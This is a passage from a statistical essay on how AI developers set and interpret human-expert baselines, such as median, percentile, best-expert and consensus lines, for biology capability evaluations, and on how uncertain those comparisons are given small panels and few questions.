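The clusters are visible here because the gap between them is so wide. Chance variation in scores hides smaller gaps. Suppose that half the experts can be expected to get 20% of questions right, the other half 40%, and everyone answers 20 questions. Luck gives each group's scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the centres are about two standard deviations apart, which is roughly where two equal bell curves merge into one. Even a thousand experts would produce something close to a single broad hump. In a panel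 of twelve, chance can also leave a gap in the middle of the scores when the population has no separate clusters.

Frederic Lord studied this problem for psychological tests in the 1960s, as Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) recount in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. They show that when raw scores are used as estimates of ability, the estimated distribution of abilities has two sources of error. One shrinks with the square root of the number of questions and the other with the square root of the number of people, so halving both takes four times as many questions and four times as many people. Other methods can do better when a very large number of people take a short test. But Tian and colleagues proved that for any method there is some distribution of abilities that it will get wrong by more than 1 / (4m) on average, where m is the number of questions,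 however many people take part. For 20 questions, that is 1.25 percentage points. A panel of twelve is far too small to get near that limit.

The developer can't identify the groups from the scores, so it has to record each expert's speciality and programming experience before the test. It can then report the groups separately and shrink each score towards its group's mean. With three or four people in a group the estimates will be poor, but readers will at least see that the overall mean combines different kinds of people.

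### Leaving out one expert at a time

A leave-one-out check shows whether a line depends on a single person. The analyst removes one expert, recomputes the line, puts her back and repeats this for everyone else. With the reconstructed Fragment Design scores, the results are:

| Possible line | All twelve experts | Range with one left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.36 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
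| 80th percentile | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best expert | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.00 |

The best score depends on one person by definition. Removing any one expert leaves the median unchanged, but removing two of the people who scored zero would raise it to 0.375, halfway across the gap between the clusters. A leave-one-out check can therefore miss a line that depends on two people, and it can't show how experts the developer never recruited would have changed the result. It is a quick way to find fragile crossings, where removing one expert moves a line past the model's score, but a line that doesn't move may still be wrong.

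### When experts disagree about the answer

The questions discussed so far have had undisputed correct answers, but hard laboratory questions don't always have one. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, the consensus baseline is 80%, which means that the panel's most common answer disagrees with the answer key on one question in five. Most of the experts may be wrong about those questions, but the key may also be wrong on some of them.

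A faulty key deprives experts of points they deserve. It also hides differences in skill, because knowing more biology doesn't help anyone choose the wrong answer listed in the key. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, measured a similar effect in radiology. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had independently checked for various conditions, and took the majority's verdict as the correct answer. They scored three other radiologists and four AI models against it.

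Under their theory, if three of the five radiologists agree on a finding, another radiologist should agree with the majority about 60% of the time. The results were close to this prediction. The three radiologists had an average accuracy of 95% where the five were unanimous, but only 63% where the five had split three to two, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The models' weaknesses showed up mainly on the clear cases. In spotting support devices such as tubes, the radiologists were right 98% of the time on images where the five were unanimous, and Google's Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time. On images that split the five, the figures were 67% and 62%. Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise reporting results separately for each level of agreement (stratifying), with the number of items at each level. They consider this especially important when even experts score low, as they do on the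 biology tests.

The advice is good, but some of the evidence is thin. In the enlarged heart example, Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists overall (0.66 against 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) but fell far behind on the images where all five radiologists agreed (0.35 against 0.70). Only six of those 162 images showed the condition, so a few mistakes could have produced the gap. Stratifying by agreement also mixes up ambiguity and difficulty. An X-ray may divide radiologists because it contains too little information, or because only the best of them can read it. In the second case, a reader who correctly disagrees with the majority loses points.

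TroubleshootingBench doesn't rely on a majority vote to decide the correct answers, since the person who wrote each question also introduced the error. But a failed experiment can have more than one plausible cause. OpenAI could report separate panel and model scores for the questions where its expert reviewers independently arrived at the same answer.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) gives a way to show that a model beats the average person when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two people are each right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. They will then agree at least p² of the time, so p can't exceed the square root of their rate of agreement. If they agree on 64% of the questions, their accuracy is at most 80%.

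In this analysis, the model's rate of agreement with the majority is a lower limit on its accuracy. On 10,000 sentence pairs that five people had each classified, the average person's accuracy was at most about 88%, while the model SemBERT agreed with the majority 92% of the time. By this argument, SemBERT was more accurate than the average person, with confidence above 99.9%.

The lower limit relies on a separate assumption that, when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. This is doubtful for a model trained on human labels, because it may have learned the mistakes too. Xu and colleagues checked the assumption on simple image tasks with known answers, but the models in those tests had learned from generated images. The method also compares the model only with the average person, so it can't show that a model has passed the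 80th percentile.

In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) gave 360 written conversations between doctors and patients to seven resident physicians and eight language models, each of which suggested three diagnoses per conversation. They divided each model's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another. A ratio above 1 means the model agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with each other. For the top diagnosis, the models' ratios ranged from 0.88 to 1.15, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest.

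Agreement between two physicians depended heavily on which two were compared, while each model agreed to a similar degree with all seven physicians. The standard deviation was sometimes several times larger for the physicians than for the models. If a single physician had supplied the answer key, a model's score could have changed severalfold depending on which physician it was.

These figures measure agreement, though, not accuracy. A model that always suggests the most common diagnosis will agree fairly well with everyone, even if it misses every unusual case. A very good diagnostician may agree with her colleagues less often because she catches what they miss. So a ratio above 1 is good evidence that a model's answers are typical of physicians, but much weaker evidence that the model is better than they are.

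*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions of neurological recovery, where nobody can know the outcome that matters for some patients. It scores predictions in the usual way for patients whose outcome is known. For the others, it measures how far the model's probability of recovery is from the experts' combined estimate, without treating that estimate as the truth. A developer could similarly leave disputed biology questions out when setting the line, and report separately how the experts' and the model's answers to them were distributed.

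## Should the line be the median expert, a high percentile or the best?

The choice depends on whose expertise the model would supply. A typical expert is a sensible standard if the worry is that a novice gets a capable adviser. If the worry is that a team no longer needs one of a field's few leading specialists, the model has to match the top of the profession, which a small panel estimates least reliably. Developers use several kinds of line, sometimes with the same panel.

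### Several lines from one virology panel

Both OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). PhD-level virologists, including some PhD candidates, wrote and reviewed its questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image. At least three published lines come from the results of the 36 experts who took the test, and a fourth is easy to estimate.

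| Possible line | Score | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline on SecureBio's chart | 21.6% | SecureBio |
| Mean | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| 78th percentile, rounded up to stand for the 80th | 31% | OpenAI |
| Best of the 36 (rough estimate) | 46% | nobody |

The text around SecureBio's chart refers to median experts. If the median is 21.6% and the mean is 22.1%, the experts' scores are roughly symmetrical, and choosing one over the other makes little difference. The estimate for the best expert assumes a bell curve with the standard deviation of 11.3 points calculated earlier. That puts the best of 36 people about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, though the real figure would be higher if the scores had a long upper tail.

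Recent models have passed all four lines. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest model it listed in June 2026. Opus 4.8's score is only one point above the estimate for the best expert, so a developer with a best-expert line could still have been unsure whether that model had passed it.

OpenAI has also raised its own line, from the 22.1% it compared GPT-5.2 with in December 2025 to the 31% it was using for GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. The change did not affect the verdict on Astra, which scored 55.78%, above both lines. Raising a line after seeing how models score would be worrying if it did change a verdict.

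The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of statistic. In early 2025 OpenAI ran the questions in a form where the model picks a single answer, and estimated the human average on that form at 40%. Switching forms changes the average by 18 points, twice the distance from the mean to the 80th percentile.

### A verdict that depended on the line

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to cover things that people wouldn't know if they were outside a field or had never tried a procedure. The 80th percentile score for PhD experts is 63% and the consensus baseline is 80%, a difference of about ten questions.

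For most of 2025, OpenAI's models scored between them.

| Model | Score | Above the 80th percentile (63%)? | Above the consensus baseline (80%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, early 2025 | 68% and 72% | yes | no |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | between 63% and 80% | yes | no |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | between 63% and 80% | yes | no |
| GPT-5.2, refusals counted as successes | 83.33% | yes | yes |
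| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63.33% | barely, or a tie | no |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as successes | 90% | yes | yes |

Deep research is a research assistant that browses the web, and its two scores are for versions with and without browsing. OpenAI reported that most of the models it tested at the time beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the consensus. A reader would conclude from the first comparison alone that the models knew more about this kind of work than four in five experts, but from the second alone that they had not caught up with the experts.

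With one fewer correct answer, Astra's unadjusted score would have been below the 80th-percentile expert's 63%. If that 63% was rounded from 38 out of 60, Astra only tied with the expert.

In April 2025 OpenAI compared the o3 family of models with experts on three troubleshooting tests, and the results show how much can depend on this choice. The models beat the human average on the single-answer version of the VCT and the 80th percentile on the tacit-knowledge test. On ProtocolQA, only a version of o3 with web browsing and no training to refuse reached the median expert's 42%. This strongest version had arguably caught up with typical experts on all three tests, but every version fell short of the consensus baselines, 80% and 54%, on two of them.

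OpenAI's safety advisers decided that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High capability threshold in biology. Three months later, OpenAI treated its next major release, ChatGPT agent, as High. Lower lines might not have led OpenAI to treat a model as High sooner, because it also uses other evidence. But they would have made it harder to describe the o3 and o4-mini results as falling short of experts.

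OpenAI later relabelled the 54% figure on ProtocolQA an 80th percentile. The system cards for deep research and o3 show that the older label, "consensus baseline", goes back to early 2025.

### A typical expert

A model that scores above the population's median beats half of all experts. The median is the easiest line to explain and the steadiest, since neither one brilliant recruit nor luck in answering moves it much. The mean can be read in a similar way when scores are symmetrical, as they seem to be on the VCT, but not on a task like ABC-Bench's Fragment Design, where no expert scored near the mean.

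The median's weakness is that on a test covering several fields, it describes a scientist who is partly out of her depth.

SecureBio addressed this problem in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a sister test of the VCT, by giving experts questions suited to their fields. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% exceeds the median of those experts. All the AI models compared scored between 48.3% and 61%. So 31% is slightly better than a typical specialist's score on this test but represents the 80th percentile on the VCT.

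Matching questions to each expert's field raises the line. In the earlier example, the virologist who scored 40% on a test that was half virology would score 60% on questions chosen for her. The models still answer the whole set, so they have to do well in every field to beat experts who each answered questions only from their own.

Models can also pass a line set at the typical expert too early for it to be useful. On the single-answer VCT, even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat the human average of 40%. Its margin seems to have been about one point, because OpenAI reported 62% for the best version of deep research and put that 21 points above GPT-4o. Once every new model passes a line, the result doesn't show which of them is more dangerous. That is a good reason to add a harder test or a second line, but a poor reason to replace the first, because every model that passes may really have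 the capability the line is meant to detect.

### A high percentile

If the line is set at the 80th percentile, one expert in five would still beat a model that has just reached it. The usual argument for such a line is that it discounts experts who lacked the skills for the task, without depending on one exceptional person.

There is no biological reason to choose the 80th percentile in particular. Anthropic uses the 75th percentile for its RNA task and also reports the 90th. If experts' VCT scores follow a bell curve, the 75th percentile is a score of about 30%, the 80th is 32% and the 90th is 37%. Moving the line from the 75th to the 80th percentile therefore raises it by about two points, which is less than the several points by which the choice of experts can shift it. Moving it from the 80th to the 90th raises it by about five points and leaves fewer panel members above the line, which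 makes its position harder to estimate.

On a mixed panel, a high percentile can stand in for specialist performance. Suppose a fifth of the experts work on the problems in the test and score far above everyone else. The 80th percentile is then near the bottom of that group, so a model that passes it performs at least as well as the weaker specialists. But the 80th percentile marks that level only if specialists make up about a fifth of the population. If they make up a tenth, it describes a good generalist. A developer that wants to compare a model with specialists would do better to identify them beforehand and use their median score.

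### The best expert

Beating the best person on a panel is a stronger result when the panel is larger.

Suppose a panel of n experts takes a test, and then one more expert from the same population takes it. Each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to get the highest score, so the additional expert beats the whole panel with probability 1 / (n + 1), whatever the distribution of scores, provided ties are rare. For a panel of 12, that is 1 in 13.

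The table shows how panel size affects the line, assuming experts' scores have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Panel size | Chance that the next expert beats everyone | Average score of the best expert | 80th percentile of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.7% | 46% | 38% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 48% | 38% |
| 36 | 2.7% | 51% | 38% |
| 57 | 1.7% | 53% | 38% |

The experts are equally good in every row, yet a developer that recruits 57 people instead of twelve gets a line seven points higher, and one that wants to be cautious can lower the line by testing fewer people. Panel size is not a sensible basis for deciding what is dangerous. Adding people to an existing panel can also raise the best score but never lower it, whereas a percentile can move either way.

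The best of twelve experts is, on average, at about the 92nd percentile of the profession, but this varies a lot between panels. In 95% of panels, that person is somewhere between the 74th percentile and the 99.8th, so "better than all twelve experts" might mean better than three quarters of the profession or better than nearly all of it. With 57 experts, the range is from the 94th percentile upwards, which makes "better than all the experts" a much more useful result.

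SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 is ambiguous about which line the model passed. It described the model's results on its written biology tests as "exceeding all expert human scores", and OpenAI repeated the phrase in its own card. This could mean that the model beat every individual expert, or that it beat the typical expert on every test. On the VCT, the scores needed to support those two claims could be more than 20 points apart. SecureBio's later report on GPT-6.2 Astra is clearer because it compares the model with median experts.

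### One good run or a good average

On the RNA task, Anthropic compares the mean of a model's eight runs with the 75th percentile and the top score of the 57 people Dyno has tested. The task has a prediction score, which measures how well the model ranks unseen sequences, and a design score, which is the measured performance of the best new sequence it proposes.

Under that rule, neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 has passed the top line, but each beat the best human in one run, Mythos 5 on design and Mythos 5.1 on prediction.

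A model that usually scores below the best human can still beat that human in its best run. Suppose the best human has a prediction score of 0.80, and a model's runs average 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each run then has about a 12% chance of beating the human, and the chance that at least one of eight does so is 62%. The mean of eight runs varies much less, with a standard error of 0.018, and would exceed 0.80 in only about one in 3,000 sets of eight runs.

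Estimating the model's chance of winning a run from its one success in eight leads to a similar conclusion. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 53%, so the model could win only rarely or be as good as the best person Dyno has tested.

The comparison is also unequal if only the best run counts, because each human appears to have had one attempt. If all 57 had been allowed eight attempts, the best human score would have been higher. Adding just eight people of the same standard to the panel would have given an 8 in 65 chance, or about 12%, of a new top score.

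All this supports Anthropic's use of the mean as a measure of ability. But someone misusing a model could run it eight times and keep the best result, if she can tell which one it is. For prediction, she could hold back some of the sequences with known scores and check each run against them. For design, she would have to make the sequences and measure them, which is slower and more expensive. The mean is therefore the better guide when a user can't recognise a good answer, and the best run is better when checking is easy. Publishing all eight scores covers both cases, and Anthropic nearly does this by plotting every run except those below the median human.

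The design score already reflects the best of several tries, because it counts only the strongest proposed sequence. Anthropic has found that the median of all the designs separates recent models better, but still uses the strongest-design score to set the lines so that model results remain comparable with the human ones.

Anthropic concludes that both models match the top performers in the job market, which is a stronger claim than that they passed its lines. The conclusion is reasonable for prediction, where the mean exceeded the 90th percentile, a level only five or six of the 57 participants beat. For design, Anthropic says only that the models passed the 75th percentile, which about 14 participants also exceeded.

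Dyno recruited participants over a long period, so someone who took the task in 2018 may have had much weaker software than someone who took it recently. If most of the 57 worked with older tools, the top score could underestimate what the best people can do today, and a model would reach the line sooner than it should.

### A vote among the experts

A consensus baseline can be higher than the score of any person on the panel. Suppose three experts answer six questions. Anna gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, Ben gets 3 and 4 wrong, and Carla gets 5 and 6 wrong. Each scores 67%. But two of the three are right on every question, so their majority vote scores 100%.

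The majority vote does better because the experts miss different questions. If all three experts had missed the same two questions, the vote would also have scored 67%. If two experts share a misconception, they outvote the third even when the third is right.

With several answer choices, a panel's most common answer can be right even when most of the experts are wrong. If 40% of experts choose the right answer and 20% choose each of the three wrong ones, a large panel's most common answer will almost certainly be right. This may be why the consensus on the tacit-knowledge test is so far above the 80th percentile.

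The consensus score, like the best score, tends to rise with the size of the panel. If each expert independently has a 60% chance of answering correctly, a majority is right 68% of the time with five experts, 75% with eleven and 85% with 25. In practice the rise levels off, because some wrong answers are popular throughout the profession. The consensus score can't exceed the share of questions on which the right answer is the most popular one. A developer that uses this line should report the number of voters, since a baseline from five experts is a different standard from one set by 50.

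It isn't obvious what kind of human ability a consensus represents, but the nearest equivalent is a committee whose members vote without talking to one another. A real team would do better on some questions, because the one person who had tried a procedure could explain it to the others instead of being outvoted. This matters for tacit knowledge, which few people have.

Comparing one model answer with a vote of many experts also favors the experts, because voting removes some of their careless mistakes. A developer could do the same for the model by asking it each question 20 times and taking its most common answer. A single model answer is better compared with a single expert's.

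Votes are also harder to count on open-ended tests than on multiple-choice tests, where counting is trivial. On ProtocolQA, experts write short answers in their own words, so someone has to decide which answers are equivalent before counting the votes to find the most common one.

### Matching the line to the threat

OpenAI's High threshold is about novices making known biological threats. A model helps a novice long before it outperforms four experts in five. Most people would consider it serious help to have a typical virologist answering questions at any hour, and very few would-be attackers have such an adviser. A model that reaches the median can also give this help to thousands of people at once. These points favour a line at the level of the typical expert, or even below.

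The main argument for a higher line is that written tests overstate how much models can help, because they leave out the work a novice would still have to do. A developer might therefore require a higher score. Safeguards also block legitimate biologists along with everyone else, and a line that is too low would block them needlessly.

A higher percentile is a crude way to allow for the real gap between tests and laboratory work, because nobody knows whether a model that scores at the 80th percentile on a test matches a median expert in practice or falls well short. Studies in which novices do laboratory work with a model's help address that question directly. If a developer has to guess, setting the line too low is the safer error. For the threat from novices, the typical expert in the relevant field seems the better line. OpenAI's 80th percentiles and consensus baseline look too demanding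 unless they compensate for panels whose members were mostly working outside their own fields.

Experts can also misuse a model. When OpenAI prepared ChatGPT agent for release, the specialists it consulted identified a separate danger that a model might help experts create, modify and use known threats. OpenAI added safeguards against this before launch, although its High threshold covers only novices. For this danger too, the right comparison is with a typical specialist, but on questions outside the user's field. Experts learn little about their own field from someone less able, but they are often beginners in neighbouring fields. A virologist who needs help with aerosols, for example, would benefit from an ordinary aerosol scientist.

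Anthropic has its expert testers score models on a scale, which captures these differences better than a single line. A score of 1 means the model is comparable to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience. A score of 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, 3 that it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 that it offers rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert. The biology testers gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2.

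Only the last of these levels clearly calls for a line at the top. It corresponds to CB-2, because a model would have to replace scarce specialists whom Anthropic calls "world-leading". Anthropic broadly follows this logic, using the average expert on the VCT for CB-1, which concerns people with basic technical training, and the two higher lines on the RNA task for CB-2.

But even 57 people may be too few to represent the top of a profession. If Dyno's participants were a random sample of theirs, the chance that at least one was in the best 5% would be 95%, but the chance that at least one was in the best 1% would be only 44%. For a panel of twelve, the chance of including anyone from the best 1% would be 11%. A model could beat everyone on such a panel and still be much worse than the few people the threshold describes.

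A developer can avoid this problem by seeking out leading specialists by name instead of hoping a sample includes them. Anthropic did so in an exercise with Mythos 5 in June 2026. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, planned how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the fungus involved and on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

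Anthropic considered this the strongest evidence for CB-2 from any single evaluation of the model. If the model had made all six teams equally good, generalists would have had a one in five chance of taking the top two places, so the result is consistent with the model closing the gap between generalists and specialists. But six teams are too few to rule out that specialists kept a moderate advantage. In the later exercise with Mythos 5.1, which had five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how far apart the two groups would have been without it.

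## When can we say that a model has passed the experts?

In 2019, Ioannis Sechopoulos and his co-authors compared a program that reads mammograms with 101 radiologists. The news site HealthExec reported that the program was "noninferior" to them, which means its accuracy wasn't worse than theirs by more than a margin fixed in advance. AuntMinnie reported in *JNCI: Breast screening AI software equals radiologists* that the program was more accurate than over 60% of the radiologists but did not outperform the best.

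A developer who says that a model has passed the experts could mean that it beats the average expert, that its score would be exceptional for a single expert, or that it outscores a certain share of experts. Each claim needs its own calculation, and evidence that amply supports one can be far too weak for another.

### Beating the average expert

The simplest method is to subtract the panel's mean from the model's score and put the earlier t interval around the difference. That interval accounts for the choice of experts but not the choice of questions, and a new set of questions would change both the experts' scores and the model's.

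Radiologists have the same problem. Several doctors read the same scans, and researchers want to draw conclusions about other doctors and other patients. Their solution is multi-reader multi-case analysis. A typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 patients who have the disease and a similar number who don't, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. A common method, which Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed in 1995 and Stephen Hillis later modified, breaks down each reader's accuracy like this:

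accuracy = average of all readers + this reader's difference from the average + error from the choice of cases

Part of the last term is common to all the readers, because a set with many faint tumours lowers everybody's accuracy at once. The variance of the panel's average is therefore

variance of the readers' scores / number of readers + shared case error

where the shared case error is the covariance between two readers' errors. More readers shrink the first term, but only more cases shrink the second.

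In *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, Chakraborty adapts the method to a program that reads scans on its own. He subtracts the program's accuracy from each radiologist's accuracy on the same cases and analyses the differences. Entering the program's accuracy as a fixed number would be a mistake because it, like the radiologists', depends on the cases.

He tries this on data from nine radiologists and a program that looks for tumours in mammograms. The measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a reader finds a random diseased case more suspicious than a random healthy one. The radiologists averaged 0.849 and the program scored 0.817.

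| Treated as a sample | 95% interval for the radiologists' lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists only | 0.009 to 0.055 | 0.012 |
| Radiologists and cases | −0.031 to 0.094 | 0.32 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. With the cases held fixed, the radiologists are clearly better. Once the cases count as a sample, the data can't show who is better. The standard error rises from 0.010 to 0.032, and nearly all of the increase comes from the shared case error, so even 900 radiologists would have left the interval almost as wide. (With a measure that also required readers to mark the tumour's location, the radiologists' lead remained significant, at p = 0.041.)

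An earlier team copied the program's ratings once for each radiologist so that standard software would accept them. Chakraborty shows that this gives the right p-value. But it also estimates the variation among radiologists as zero, so he warns against using it to plan a new study.

The full analysis for a biology test requires each expert's result on each question, but a rough version is possible for SecureBio's virology test. Its experts often answered only some of the questions, so the spread between their scores already includes much of the luck in which questions they got. The standard error of their mean is 11.3 / √36, or 1.9 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions, which gives a standard error of √(0.5578 × 0.4422 / 322), or 2.8 points. The combined standard error is √(1.9² + 2.8²), or about 3.4 points. Astra's lead over the experts' mean of 22.1% is 33.7 points, with an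 interval of roughly 27 to 40. These results strongly support the claim that the model beats the average expert on this test.

### Treating the experts as fixed

Many studies don't account for the variation between experts. *FOCUS* (2026), which presents a model for diagnosing tumours of the brain and spinal cord during surgery, compares the model with the mean of six readers. Its significance test randomly reverses the sign of the differences on individual cases but keeps the same six readers. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) compares AI models with three radiologists, who have five, seven and nine years of experience in reading mammograms, but three is too few to show much about how radiologists in general vary.

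*Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* had four experienced chest radiologists and one trainee judge the quality of scans produced by a deep-learning method and an older method. The main analysis treated the five observers as fixed, following published advice for cases where observers are few or unrepresentative. A second analysis treated them as a sample, which widened the intervals. In the full-dose scans, the deep-learning method's advantage on two of the quality questions was then no longer significant.

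The advice is sensible, because five people give a poor estimate of how much observers vary. But treating the observers as fixed narrows the interval only because the claim then covers just those five people. The uncertainty about other observers remains. If OpenAI treated the twelve TroubleshootingBench experts as fixed, it could say that Astra did better on average than those twelve people, but not that it did better than scientists with PhDs in general.

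### A score that would be exceptional for an expert

Neuropsychologists often want to know whether one patient's score is abnormal, and they may have only a dozen healthy people to compare it with. John Crawford and David Howell proposed a test for this in 1998:

t = (x − mean) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

x is the patient's score, and s is the standard deviation of the n healthy people's scores. The analyst compares t with a Student's t distribution that has n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a model, the question is whether its score could plausibly belong to one more expert from the same population.

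In the example of five virologists, the mean score was 35%, the standard deviation was 12.9 points and the model scored 45%. That gives t = 10 / (12.9 × √1.2), or about 0.71. With four degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-value is 0.26. This is also an estimate of the share of virologists who would beat the model, so the model's score isn't exceptional.

An ordinary one-sample t test divides by s / √n instead and gives t = 1.73 for the same data. As the CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains, the ordinary test treats the single score as a constant, while Crawford and Howell assume that it varies as much as the other scores. The ordinary test is right for a claim about the average expert if the questions are fixed, but people who use it to call a model exceptional will be wrong very often.

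The next table shows how many standard deviations above the panel's mean a model must score to support each claim, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The thresholds don't account for question noise in the model's score.

| Panel size | To beat the average expert | To be exceptional among experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.34 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1.87 |
| 19 | 0.40 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 0.28 | 1.71 |
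| Very large | close to 0 | 1.64 |

A large panel makes it possible to detect a tiny lead over the average, but it hardly changes what counts as exceptional.

On TroubleshootingBench, if the experts' standard deviation was 10 points, their mean was about 28%. Astra's 48.44% then gives t = 1.96 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, so the score would only just count as exceptional. If the standard deviation was above roughly 12 points, it would not. The test also assumes that expert scores follow a bell curve, and this assumption is weakest in the upper tail, which the test uses.

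### The share of experts outscored

The third claim doesn't require expert scores to be normally distributed. If a model would outscore a share q of the expert population, the number of panel members it beats follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that it beats all n of them is qⁿ. That chance is less than 5% if q is below 0.05^(1/n). So if a model beats the whole panel, we can say with 95% confidence that it outscores at least a share 0.05^(1/n) of the population.

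| Experts on the panel, all beaten | Share of the population outscored |
|---|---|
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 12 | at least 78% |
| 19 | at least 85% |
| 36 | at least 92% |
| 57 | at least 95% |

On a small panel, losing to a single expert greatly weakens what we can say about a model. One model beat eleven of twelve experts on ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, but that result only supports saying that it outscores at least 66% of such experts. The mammography program outscored 60% of 101 radiologists, which gives an interval of about 51% to 69%, so it probably outscores more than half the profession, but perhaps only slightly more.

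SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests. On the virology test, if the comparison used all 36 experts, Sol outscores at least 92% of virologists like them. Crawford and Howell's test would give a figure of about 99.6%, based on Sol's score of roughly 54%. The two figures differ mostly because Crawford and Howell's test assumes that experts' scores follow a bell curve.

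The summary gives no panel sizes for the other three tests, so we can't interpret the result. It would be impressive if each panel had 36 experts, but if each had five, Sol might be better than only slightly more than half of the relevant specialists.

The number of questions each expert answered also matters. SecureBio's earlier report on GPT-5.5 placed the model in the "100th percentile" on all four tests, which it defined as outperforming every expert who took the test. But according to a caption to the results for World-Class Bio, a test of very rare knowledge, there was one exception, an expert who had answered only two questions. If answers are marked right or wrong, someone who answers two questions can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so whether the model beats that expert is mostly luck.

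An expert who answered only a few questions shouldn't count as much as a colleague who answered fifty. For a similar case, in which each radiologist had read a different number of mammograms, *Docs are ROCs* (2020) recommends a random-effects meta-analysis, which combines results of unequal precision and allows for real differences between readers. That method works for comparing the model with the average expert. To calculate the share of experts the model outscored, a developer could set a minimum number of questions before testing starts and leave out anyone who answered fewer.

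Once a model beats every expert, more tests of this kind add little. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe points out that experts can't write reliable answers to questions beyond them. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, then checking the predictions against those results.

### How uncertain is the model's own score?

SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least ten times on each knowledge test and reported 52.0% ± 0.3% for virology and 53.2% ± 0.6% for World-Class Bio. Those margins cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. World-Class Bio has 96 questions, and a different 96 could easily have produced a different score, an uncertainty that more runs would not reduce. The standard error from the choice of questions is up to √(0.532 × 0.468 / 96), or about 5 points, so the 95% interval extends up to about 10 points on each side of the score.

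Dropping questions makes a score more uncertain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* used only the 107 text questions out of the 279 in the new version of the virology test. A score of 50% is then uncertain by about 9 points either way, instead of about 6 with all 279.

The usual 95% interval for a proportion p of correct answers on m questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / m). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested this interval on 80,000 simulated test results for which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, it contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow. The usual formula fails completely when a model gets everything right,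 even on only 20 questions, because the interval then has no width and rules out any true score below 100%.

They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true score that could plausibly have produced the observed result:

(p + z²/2m ± z × √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96

For twenty out of twenty, it runs from 84% to 100%.

The choice of interval formula changes one of Astra's results. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra got 54 of 60 questions right if refusals count as successes. The usual interval, 82.4% to 97.6%, is entirely above the 80% line, but the Wilson interval, 79.9% to 95.3%, includes it. Decisions about safeguards shouldn't depend on a difference like that, but it shows that 60 questions are too few to settle whether Astra is above the line.

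Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. This is doubtful when a model answers all three questions about each TroubleshootingBench protocol. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, the standard correction for grouping still gave intervals too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups came close to the right coverage.

### ProtocolQA

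ProtocolQA is the one test in OpenAI's High category on which Astra scored below the line. The test has 108 questions, and results from 19 experts set the line at 54%. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes.

If refusals count as successes, Astra's adjusted score corresponds to 49 correct answers out of 108, with a Wilson interval of 36.3% to 54.8%. This interval contains the 54% line, even if we treat the line as exact, so we can't tell whether Astra is below it. If refusals count as failures, the interval for the unadjusted score is 32.5% to 50.8%, which puts Astra below the line. The result for the adjusted score depends on the choice of confidence limit, because a one-sided 95% upper limit would be 53.3%, just under the line. A developer should therefore choose its confidence level before it sees the score.

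The line, the experts' 80th percentile, is also uncertain. The earlier bell-curve calculation gave an interval of about 47% to 64% for it, and Astra's 45.37% was just below that interval. But the calculation didn't include the uncertainty in Astra's score.

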